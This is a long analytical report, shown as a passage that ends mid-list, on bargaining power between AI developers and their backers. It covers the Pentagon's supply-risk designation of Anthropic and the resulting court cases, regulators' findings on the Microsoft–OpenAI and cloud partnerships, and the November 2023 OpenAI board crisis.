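Agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's order. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026.

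Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had used two procurement laws. Lin's court in California heard the challenges to the designation under the older law and to the orders from Trump and Hegseth. She suspended all three measures on March 26 and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and exceeded the powers Congress gave them, but she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. By the time she ruled, the government had dropped its original claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation and was arguing instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

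The challenge under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the appeals court in Washington, D.C., which refused on April 8 to suspend that designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas stressed that an AI model might behave unpredictably, while Judge Karen Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

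The court ruled 2–1 for the department on September 25, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Lin and Katsas applied different laws, but they also disagreed about how far judges should trust the department's view of a technology that nobody can fully inspect.

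Together, the rulings allow the department to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but do not allow a government-wide ban or a boycott by contractors in unrelated business. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, described much the same division after the first round of rulings in April.

The Pentagon took about two months longer than planned to remove Claude because so many of its systems used it, according to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean article based on BBC reporting. By early October it had stopped using Anthropic's products and expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition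 was still pending on November 20, when Morse judged from earlier cases that the full court would probably take it up (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Any customer may stop buying, and Lin said repeatedly that the department could choose whichever AI supplier it liked. A private customer can also tell its own suppliers which components to use in its products. But it cannot order other customers to leave, forbid its contractors from dealing with a company on unrelated work, officially label the company a security risk or compel it to deliver. Lin treated such measures as uses of sovereign power because they went beyond awarding or ending a contract.

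As a government supplier, Anthropic had defenses that a private company's supplier would lack. The First Amendment restrains the government, but it would not have helped Imagination if Apple had dropped the company for criticizing Apple in the press.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This is a reasonable argument for ending the contract, but a much weaker one for barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

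### When pressure worked

Intel, Acer and GT accepted the other side's terms, while Anthropic did not. Imagination had little to accept or refuse, because Apple was leaving anyway.

| Pressured firm | Its alternatives | Cost to the other side of a break | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | No other operating system with comparable sales | Moderate, since AMD's chips also ran Windows | Gave up NSP |
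| Acer | Android without Google's apps or help | Small | Canceled the launch |
| Imagination | Other customers, who together paid about as much as Apple | Small once Apple had its own design | Lost Apple, then sold itself |
| GT | Its furnace business, until it built the plant | One phone feature, and much of the $439 million after the plant was built | Accepted the terms, later went bankrupt |
| Anthropic | Many commercial customers | Months of work to replace Claude | Refused and lost the department's business |

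Having few alternatives seems to explain the most about these cases. Intel and Acer each needed their partner's continued cooperation for nearly everything else they sold in the same market, while Anthropic could do without the Defense Department. The department had other suppliers, so neither side could easily force the other to give way, and they parted. This is what we would expect from Emerson's equation, since neither depended much on the other.

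Sunk investment mattered most for GT, and only after it had signed. It explains little about Intel, which had spent money on NSP but could abandon it and keep its main business. A concession is easier to extract when it matters less to the company making it, whatever the balance of dependence. Intel and Acer gave up side projects to protect their main businesses, whereas Anthropic would have had to give up limits that Amodei considered essential to the company's purpose.

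It is harder to assess how much carrying out a threat would hurt the side making it, because that side has reason to hide the harm. Google could lose Acer without much harm. The Defense Department carried out its threat although replacing Claude was slow and inconvenient, perhaps partly to warn other suppliers. Lin thought the punishment was meant as a public example. Carrying out a threat against one company can make sense even if it looks too harmful to the side making it, when many other companies are watching.

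IBM's experience shows that a company may refuse a supplier's demands even when it depends on that supplier. IBM sold personal computers with Windows, but it also sold its own operating system, OS/2, and office software that competed with Microsoft's. Microsoft offered IBM better terms if it stopped promoting these products. Jackson found that when IBM refused, Microsoft punished it with higher prices, less support and a Windows 95 license that came only minutes before the product's launch. IBM depended on Microsoft about as much as other computer makers did, but it had much more to lose by giving in than Intel had with NSP.

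There are too few cases to separate these conditions or estimate how often pressure succeeds. The cases also became public for reasons connected with how they ended. Jackson could describe Gates's threat because the government had sued Microsoft and obtained its emails. Imagination's shares traded in London, so it had to announce the loss of its main customer, and GT's negotiations became public because it went bankrupt. If Alibaba had kept saying that Acer's launch fell through for "internal reasons", Google's part in it might never have come out.

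In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over its Android agreements. It found that the agreements had kept several large manufacturers from selling devices that ran Amazon's version of Android. Those manufacturers had mostly complied without a public dispute. Threats that fail quietly are even harder to find, because a company that ignores one without consequence has little reason to mention it, and the company that made it has good reason to hide the failure.

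## Regulators' files and contracts in AI partnerships

Merger regulators can order companies to hand over emails, board papers and draft contracts, so their files contain evidence of pressure that never became public. But regulators collect it to answer the narrow question of whether one company has gained so much say over another that the law should treat the deal as a merger. Before publishing, they also remove commercially sensitive details, which often include who pressed whom and about what.

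### Legal tests of control

UK law recognizes three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, usually a majority of the votes, followed by de facto control over a company's policy and then material influence on it. "Policy" means how the company behaves in its market, including its strategy and commercial goals. If an investor moves up a level, the change can count as a new merger. The CMA can review it only if the target's UK sales or the two companies' combined share of a market is large enough, and normally only within four months of the deal or of the facts becoming known.

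The CMA looks at votes and board seats, but also at supply relationships and at loans whose terms go beyond protecting the lender's money. In a 2024 decision on Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, a French AI developer, it added commitments to buy compute, distribution agreements and possible future collaboration as sources of influence that matter in AI. The CMA then asks whether the arrangement makes the developer dependent on its partner, and whether that dependency lets the partner influence or control the developer's commercial policy. This is close to Emerson's definition of power, but the CMA must also decide how much power is too much.

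The European Union's merger regulation uses a single test, under which one company controls another if it can exercise "decisive influence" over it through shares, contracts or any other means. This test is harder to meet than the UK's material influence test but, in one respect, easier to meet than the UK's test for de facto control. An investor that can veto a company's budget, business plan or choice of senior managers normally has decisive influence, even though it cannot impose its own choices. In the UK, such a veto is evidence only of material influence. Under the European Commission's guidance, a long supply contract or a supplier's loan can also amount to control when combined with a shareholding or similar link. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in June 2024 that the Commission had examined whether Microsoft had gained lasting control over OpenAI and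 concluded that it had not.

### The CMA's file on Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023 because it suspected that Microsoft's part in Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive had increased Microsoft's control over OpenAI. It had twice chosen not to investigate the partnership. In 2019, its staff thought the AI industry was at too early a stage, and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023, after Microsoft sent a briefing note about its new agreements with OpenAI, the staff decided against an inquiry because Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and the agreements did not change that.

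Microsoft had little to lose when it acknowledged in May 2024 that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The CMA had run out of time to act on the 2019 investment, so only a later move from material influence to de facto control could still count as a merger.

In its early submissions, OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control, because OpenAI alone chose which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. In September 2024 it changed its account, describing Microsoft's position in relation to "five critical inputs" and giving examples of Microsoft using its leverage. The CMA removed the names of the inputs from the published decision.

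By then OpenAI was raising money from new investors and planning a restructuring that needed Microsoft's approval. An active inquiry was useful to OpenAI in those talks, so it had a reason to describe Microsoft as powerful, just as it once had a reason to describe itself as independent. Neither account is strong evidence alone. The companies' internal documents are better evidence because most were not written for a regulator.

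The CMA first considered Microsoft's funding of OpenAI, which exceeded $13 billion but came with few formal rights. The 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed Microsoft to appoint a director to the board of the OpenAI nonprofit, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements omitted this right. From December 2023 until it gave up the right in July 2024, Microsoft could send a non-voting observer. Internal documents nevertheless showed regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers, and occasions on which Microsoft used its position as the largest funder to influence OpenAI's commercial policy considerably. This source of influence was weakening by the time of the decision, as OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft, and had obtained a credit line from a group of banks.

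Compute gave Microsoft a stronger hold on OpenAI. Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier for years, while OpenAI's needs grew rapidly. The CMA found that Microsoft's control of supply had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. On January 21, 2025, Microsoft loosened the arrangement and let OpenAI build extra capacity with others, mainly for research and training. This made possible the Stargate Project, a data center venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion. But Microsoft kept a right of first refusal over new capacity, so OpenAI could buy elsewhere only what Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft also remained the sole host of OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their software. Even after these changes, the CMA concluded that Microsoft could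 use compute to exert a high degree of influence.

Microsoft also held an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology, with some exceptions. The best known is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter describes as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI kept the exclusive rights to AGI. Other clauses required consent for some of OpenAI's commercial activities. Early in the inquiry, both companies told the CMA how these clauses worked. The CMA redacted their explanation, then wrote that the internal documents had nevertheless "revealed numerous instances" of something it also redacted. The documents evidently did not fit the companies' first account.

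Against this, the CMA weighed cases in which OpenAI had acted independently. In August 2023, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which competed for Microsoft's existing business customers, and in May 2024 it added features for Google Drive as well as Microsoft's OneDrive. Microsoft supplied these examples to argue that OpenAI was independent, but both were public launches that anyone could check. A company that controlled OpenAI's commercial policy would probably have stopped the launch of ChatGPT Enterprise.

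The CMA's conclusion covers only the partnership "in its current form". The CMA gave particular weight to the looser compute terms that Microsoft had announced six weeks before the decision. It did not say whether Microsoft would have had de facto control if full exclusivity had continued. Companies under investigation have a reason to reduce their influence over a partner before the regulator decides, so the inquiry itself may have changed the partnership.

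The published decision has more than a hundred redactions in 23 pages, many of them at the most important points. In one sentence about Microsoft's documents, both the aspect of the OpenAI relationship they discussed and the reason given are redacted. Readers can therefore see that the CMA found evidence of pressure over compute, but not whether Microsoft threatened to withhold capacity or only noted that it could.

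### What the US study found

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, can order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what they handed over up to September 2024. It discloses more about the terms than the CMA did but less about which partnership each term belonged to, so many findings concern "at least one partnership".

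At least one partnership let the cloud provider's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Advance notice gives a provider time to object before a decision is final, but not the power to veto it. The FTC staff found that use of these rights varied.

Microsoft and OpenAI also shared a director, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's board in March 2023. He owed duties to each company and did not represent Microsoft at OpenAI, so a count of Microsoft's appointees to OpenAI's board would be zero and would miss this contact between the companies.

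In at least one case, the developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold through its own API, and it could not release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud. Such a clause gives customers less reason to leave the cloud and buy from the developer directly. This weakens the developer's outside option, even though the provider has no say under the clause over what the developer builds.

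Developers also promised to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud, which the FTC staff called "circular spending". Suppose a provider invests $4 billion, the developer spends all of it on the provider's cloud, and supplying a dollar of computing costs the provider 60 cents. The provider then gets $4 billion of shares for $2.4 billion. One provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership. At least one company had said publicly that the investment and the cloud commitment were separate, but the documents suggested that several companies saw them as linked.

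| Partnership | Reported investment by January 2025 | Reported promise to spend on the investor's cloud | CMA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" | Material influence since 2019, but not control |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise made with the latest investment | Too little UK business to review |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | No material influence |

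Anthropic had reportedly promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested.

The providers learned a great deal about their partners. At least one saw customer counts and weekly revenue trends, and at least one partnership exchanged employees, who might spend most of their time at the other company. One provider described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for the computing that AI would need. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a party that knows more can get its way without the right to decide, so this information could give a provider some real authority and also help it replace its partner. One provider called its partnership a "bridge" to use until its own model was competitive. Nadella said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", along with the people, compute and data.

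Developers found it much harder to replace their providers. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving its software to Azure in December 2020, 17 months after agreeing to do so. Amazon and Google each design AI chips that they offer only through their own clouds, so a developer that leaves may have to rewrite the software that runs on those chips. In late 2023, developers reported waiting months for AI chips from the major clouds, so a developer with a legal right to use another supplier could still find that none had capacity.

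The FTC staff did not judge whether any of this was illegal or harmed competition. In the last part of the report, they listed possible effects to watch, such as higher switching costs and less compute and talent for other developers. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak supported publishing the findings about the partnerships' terms but dissented from the discussion of possible effects (Holyoak, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*). Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman a few days later, joined her statement.

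Holyoak also wanted future studies to examine whether contracts between these companies contain design requirements that restrict what users can say or see. If they do, a provider could influence how a model behaves without affecting the developer's prices or choice of customers. The staff report did not cover this, and a merger regulator might also miss it, because the merger test concerns commercial policy.

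The CMA's other AI cases help only a little in measuring influence. In May 2024 it found that Microsoft did not have material influence over Mistral, in which it had invested about €15 million. In September it decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic fell outside its powers because the companies did too little business in the UK. The CMA therefore did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence, and the result is not evidence that Amazon lacked it.

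In November 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Google lacked material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic was buying compute from both Google and Amazon, while OpenAI had been buying all of its compute from Microsoft. The results fit the idea that a supplier has less influence over a company with alternatives, but Google had also invested much less than Microsoft, which could explain the difference.

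### How the terms changed, 2019 to 2026

The CMA's decision describes the partnership up to early 2025. Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their agreement twice since then.

| Date | Compute | OpenAI's technology | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Only from Microsoft | Microsoft alone sells new products of the partnership | Microsoft can block major decisions and may appoint a director |
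| March 2021 | Only from Microsoft | OpenAI may sell some products too | Right to appoint a director continues |
| January 2023 | Only from Microsoft | Exclusive license, with exceptions such as AGI | No right to appoint a director |
| January 2025 | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity and sole hosting of the API | Exclusive license continues | OpenAI promises to buy more from Azure |
| October 2025 | No first refusal, but Microsoft still hosts the API | License runs to 2032 | Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI, which promises to buy $250 billion from Azure |
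| April 2026 | Any cloud, with new products on Azure first | License to 2032 is no longer exclusive | Cap on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft |

In the restructuring of October 28, 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation and Microsoft received ordinary shares in place of its capped right to profits. PYMNTS's *Microsoft's AI Bet Keeps Paying Off Across Cloud, Copilot and Code* put Microsoft's stake at 27%, and CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, gave its value as $135 billion. The stake would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's latest funding rounds. Microsoft did not give up any shares, but its stake was diluted when OpenAI sold new ones to others.

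The companies also extended the arrangement under which OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue. Citing The Information, Lahiri (2026) reported in *Microsoft Locks In 20% Of OpenAI's Revenue Until 2032* that the payments had previously been due to end in 2030. The extension lasted about six months. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft announced that the payments would continue only through 2030, at the same percentage and up to a total cap. In return, Microsoft would no longer pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The amended agreement also allows OpenAI to sell all its products on any cloud, although they go to Azure first unless Microsoft does not provide what they need.

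The size of the cap is not public. Particle News, which aggregates press reports, put it at $38 billion. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach that figure after earning $190 billion.

The payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress either. According to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, this appears to refer to the AGI clause, under which Microsoft's exclusive rights would have ended once OpenAI reached AGI. The October agreement had already assigned an expert panel to verify any claim that OpenAI had done so. Dropping the link benefited Microsoft because a scientific judgment could no longer stop its income. It also spared OpenAI a dispute with its largest shareholder over what counted as AGI.

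Microsoft and OpenAI do not seem to have changed their partnership terms again in July 2026. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, wrote on July 28 that the companies had revised their partnership "again", but the terms in that article are the April ones, including the nonexclusive license through 2032 and the cap on payments. CentrumXP also dated the change to April in its coverage of the annual report Microsoft published that week.

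### Dependence in the other direction

Microsoft now depends on OpenAI too, because of how much OpenAI pays it. In the year to June 2026 Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share, CentrumXP reported. That was about 7% of the $331.8 billion in revenue in Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026). *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI brought in $10 billion the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than either Xbox or search and advertising. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reported an estimate from Microsoft's filings that about 70% of its AI revenue came from OpenAI.

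OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, about as much as Microsoft earned from it in an average quarter that year. If Microsoft cut OpenAI off, it would lose a very large customer, put that debt at risk and reduce the value of its 27% stake in OpenAI.

Microsoft's commitments to landlords last longer than its customers' commitments to it. At the end of June, Microsoft had signed leases worth $329.1 billion, mostly for data centers, that had not yet started and would run for up to 20 years. Its commercial customers had promised it $678 billion of future business, with an average duration of about 2.3 years. OpenAI's promise of $250 billion, some of which it has presumably already spent, equals more than a third of that. A supplier in this position is exposed to hold-up by its largest customers.

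A cloud provider's exposure to its AI developer depends on who else would rent the capacity. One provider in the FTC study thought its risk was limited because it could resell or use anything it built for its developer. That was reasonable while compute was scarce, and Microsoft said in July 2024 that it could not meet demand. The 11% overstates Microsoft's dependence during a shortage, because other customers would take OpenAI's place, but the same contracts would give OpenAI much more leverage in a glut. Microsoft does not disclose its profit margin on this business (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*), so outsiders cannot calculate how much it would lose by replacing OpenAI with ordinary customers.

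OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services also reduces its leverage, because it can't credibly threaten to take all its business elsewhere. It can still decide where to buy anything beyond that amount, and its need for compute has kept growing.

### Alternatives and other causes

The order of events mostly fits the view that a company gains leverage as it gains alternatives. OpenAI found new investors in October 2024 and won looser compute terms three months later. It signed with Amazon in November 2025, and in February 2026 the two companies announced that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. By the time exclusivity ended in April, OpenAI already had deals with the clouds of both Amazon and Google (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). The amendment therefore partly authorized what OpenAI was already doing.

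Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for more than five years. After January 2025, its right of first refusal lasted nine months and its exclusive license another six. The bargaining models may explain why these later changes came faster. By their logic, once OpenAI could buy part of its compute elsewhere, even a mediocre second supplier strengthened its position.

The October 2025 restructuring fits less well. OpenAI had more suppliers and investors than ever, yet Microsoft obtained 27% of the company, a longer license and a promise of $250 billion in sales. This was probably because OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval by the end of the year to secure SoftBank's money, and other compute suppliers could not replace that approval. A partner's leverage therefore has to be assessed separately for each thing it can withhold, as the CMA did, because a company may be free to change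 its cloud provider but still need that provider's approval to change its legal structure.

Microsoft had its own reasons to give up exclusivity. An exclusive supplier has to meet its customer's whole demand or keep granting exceptions, and OpenAI's demand had become enormous. The day after the restructuring closed, Nadella told analysts that Microsoft was willing to turn down business that was too concentrated, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. If all the demand came for one kind of service, he said, "that's really not a long-term business we want to be in". A supplier that intends to turn down business gains little from a right of first refusal. Nadella's remarks are not decisive, since executives tend to describe losses as choices, but they are consistent with Microsoft's decision in January 2025 to let others build Stargate, at a time when it could not meet the demand it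 already had.

Microsoft also received something each time it gave up some control. It got a large new Azure order in January 2025 and the $250 billion commitment in October, and in April 2026 it stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. It seems to have traded control over where OpenAI bought compute for guaranteed sales and more predictable income, a trade that a company with more bargaining power might also make.

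Regulators account for some of the other changes. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while the CMA and the FTC were both investigating, although it said it did so because of the new board's progress. The timing suggests that the seat had become a liability, but not that Microsoft had lost leverage over OpenAI.

Microsoft also found alternatives to OpenAI. The technology reporter Bort wrote that in November 2025 it invested $5 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure services. Microsoft put Claude into parts of Copilot, its AI assistant. In April 2026, it told investors that its own models were generating images in Bing and PowerPoint. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) described the revised agreement as freeing Microsoft to compete with OpenAI directly. If both companies' alternatives improve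 together, the terms can loosen without either gaining an advantage.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft stayed at 20% of revenue throughout, although OpenAI's alternatives were improving and the rate was an obvious term to renegotiate. OpenAI got a cap and an earlier end date, which will reduce the total it pays only if its revenue grows enough. It may have preferred the freedom to choose its suppliers to a lower rate, or Microsoft may have resisted harder on price than on exclusivity.

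OpenAI and Anthropic have a small group of alternative cloud providers. Microsoft and Amazon have each invested in both developers. Google is a large shareholder in Anthropic and also sells compute to OpenAI. A developer that uses one provider as leverage against another is usually dealing with companies that also develop their own models and have invested in one of its competitors. It can get better terms by switching among them, but it would find it much harder to escape demands they all shared.

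## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. It had the legal right to do this without anyone's permission. Over the next few days, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered all of them jobs. By Tuesday night, the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving.

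Outsiders know more about these five days than about almost any other dispute between an AI developer and its backers, because Elon Musk's lawsuit brought the participants' text messages into court and put most of the main figures under oath.

### What the board could do

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit company in 2019. By 2023 the nonprofit ran that company through a wholly owned management entity, which the agreement with investors put in charge of strategy, management and daily operations. The CMA noted that investors could vote only on the kinds of matters that usually protect an investor's money. Even Microsoft, the largest investor, was not a member of the nonprofit and could not vote out its directors.

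OpenAI's board had six members at the start of November. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The three outside members were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Altman and Brockman would presumably have voted together, so removing Altman required the votes of all four other members.

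Sutskever's vote was therefore essential. In a deposition on October 1, 2025, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were not "obviously friendly with Sam". When the outside directors asked him for evidence, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to them, because he thought Altman would otherwise find a way to end the discussions, and he used a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, by then the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not ask the other people named in the memo for their side.

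The outside directors also had complaints. Toner and McCauley had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Toner testified that she was used to the board knowing little and had concluded that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee the company (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority, while Altman had most of the information and therefore much of the real authority. Dismissing him was one of the few big decisions the directors could make without his help. The CMA found that their reasons for dismissing him were unrelated to Microsoft.

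### From dismissal to return

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday, November 16, and named Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They gave her less than a day's notice. On Friday, Murati called Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman of his dismissal at noon Pacific time, GeekWire reported.

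The board announced the firing immediately afterward, explaining only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had also removed Brockman from the board, and he left the company within hours, as did the head of research and a few other researchers. Scott emailed colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman that they would resign too.

On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had an idea. By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had done the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"), and were ready to file the papers when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that taking in the OpenAI team would cost about $25 billion, a figure Nadella later confirmed in a deposition. This would have covered pay and unvested equity, meaning shares that OpenAI had promised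 employees but they did not yet own. The estimate was almost twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

The directors briefly had an alternative of their own. Sutskever said in his deposition that Toner told the other directors that weekend about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. He was very unhappy about the proposal but recalled that the other directors were a lot more supportive. The proposal went no further after a call in which Anthropic's leaders raised practical obstacles.

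The board was also negotiating with Altman. In texts to Murati on Sunday night, Altman complained that the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". D'Angelo was seeking agreement on a new arrangement, but Altman wrote that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. The directors announced that they stood by their decision. They replaced Murati, who had sided with Altman, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Just before midnight Nadella announced that Altman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.

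On Monday the board received a letter whose signatories threatened to leave for the new Microsoft subsidiary unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured staff there were jobs for everyone. Murati signed first, and within days more than 750 people had signed, including Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. At trial he said he had feared that the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and he called his reversal a "Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site.

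On Tuesday morning Scott confirmed publicly that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to come. That night OpenAI announced Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. The changes took effect on November 29.

### Choosing the new directors

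On Tuesday, while negotiating his return, Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about who should sit on the new board. None of the four had a seat on it. The court first released the messages with the rejected candidates' names blacked out, then restored them when Nadella testified on May 11, 2026.

Scott answered the suggestion of Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, with a "strong strong no", GeekWire reported from the newer version. Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a video game executive, until Nadella pointed out that Gordon had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to competitors.

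The three executives suggested many others, including former heads of Xerox, LinkedIn and the Gates Foundation. Scott jokingly offered himself, and Nadella gave that a thumbs down. Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a safety background. Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem and had wanted a board mature enough to keep OpenAI from falling apart.

Altman then proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Smith thought Summers too "mercurial" and the plan too risky. Altman replied that he disliked it too but would accept it to save the company, and he asked whether the Microsoft executives could accept it too. Nadella asked for Summers's phone number, and Summers got the seat.

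Microsoft had mixed success in influencing the board's membership. Greene and Gordon never joined, but neither do most people considered in a board search, so their absence is weak evidence of Microsoft's influence. Summers was appointed despite Smith's doubts, although Nadella may have settled them by phone. American Bazaar reported that none of the 13 or 14 people Microsoft suggested got a seat at first. One of Nadella's suggestions, Sue Desmond-Hellmann of the Gates Foundation, joined in March 2024.

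This looks more like a consent right than a power to appoint. Microsoft's executives could hinder candidates they disliked but could not appoint their own. Altman chose to seek their consent, though no contract obliged him to consult Microsoft about the nonprofit's directors. That he did so during the crisis is better evidence of Microsoft's influence than what happened to any one candidate.

The outgoing directors also won concessions in exchange for their votes. D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, stayed on the board. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024, and he had to accept an investigation into the events behind his firing, which the new directors assigned to a law firm. He probably would not have agreed to these terms, which he described to Microsoft as "bullshit", if the old board had had no power left.

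### Who brought Altman back

Musk claimed that Microsoft had helped engineer a "coup" and seize OpenAI's board. Marc Toberoff, one of his lawyers, told reporters that a profit-seeking corporation had essentially chosen the directors of the charity that was supposed to govern its partner (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who has children with Musk, had once texted him that Microsoft was not in control, but she testified that the crisis changed her view of the partnership. She took Nadella's boast of being below, above and around OpenAI to mean complete control.

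The texts support the argument by Musk's lawyers that Microsoft had a real say in how the crisis ended, although it did not get what it wanted on Summers. Microsoft cannot have planned the crisis, since it heard about the dismissal only minutes ahead, but the lawyers' argument did not depend on Microsoft having started it.

According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored those views. When a lawyer asked what he could have done if it had, he answered, "None." People Matters, a business publication, reported that he also denied demanding that OpenAI reinstate Altman.

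Nadella was right about the law, but the board could also legally have ignored 750 resignation threats, and the staff still had influence. That influence depended on what would happen if the directors refused. They risked losing their staff, and they would have had to run what was left of OpenAI on computers that Microsoft supplied. Published accounts of the exhibits mention no threat to cut off computing power, but the directors knew that Microsoft provided it.

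Microsoft was also under pressure because it had built its AI products on OpenAI's models. Nadella testified that it had taken "a massive dependency" on the company. In his deposition he called the hiring plan "definitely not my preferred thing", but he thought losing the staff to competitors would have been worse. He told the jury that Microsoft had wanted to "hang on to the band", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. This testimony makes the offer look more like a defense of Microsoft's investment than a bid for power, though it was no easier for the directors to resist.

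The CMA read both companies' internal documents and came to a view between Nadella's and that of Musk's lawyers, describing Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". It gave four reasons:

- The directors had dismissed Altman for their own reasons and without consulting Microsoft.
- Microsoft had very little direct contact with them afterwards.
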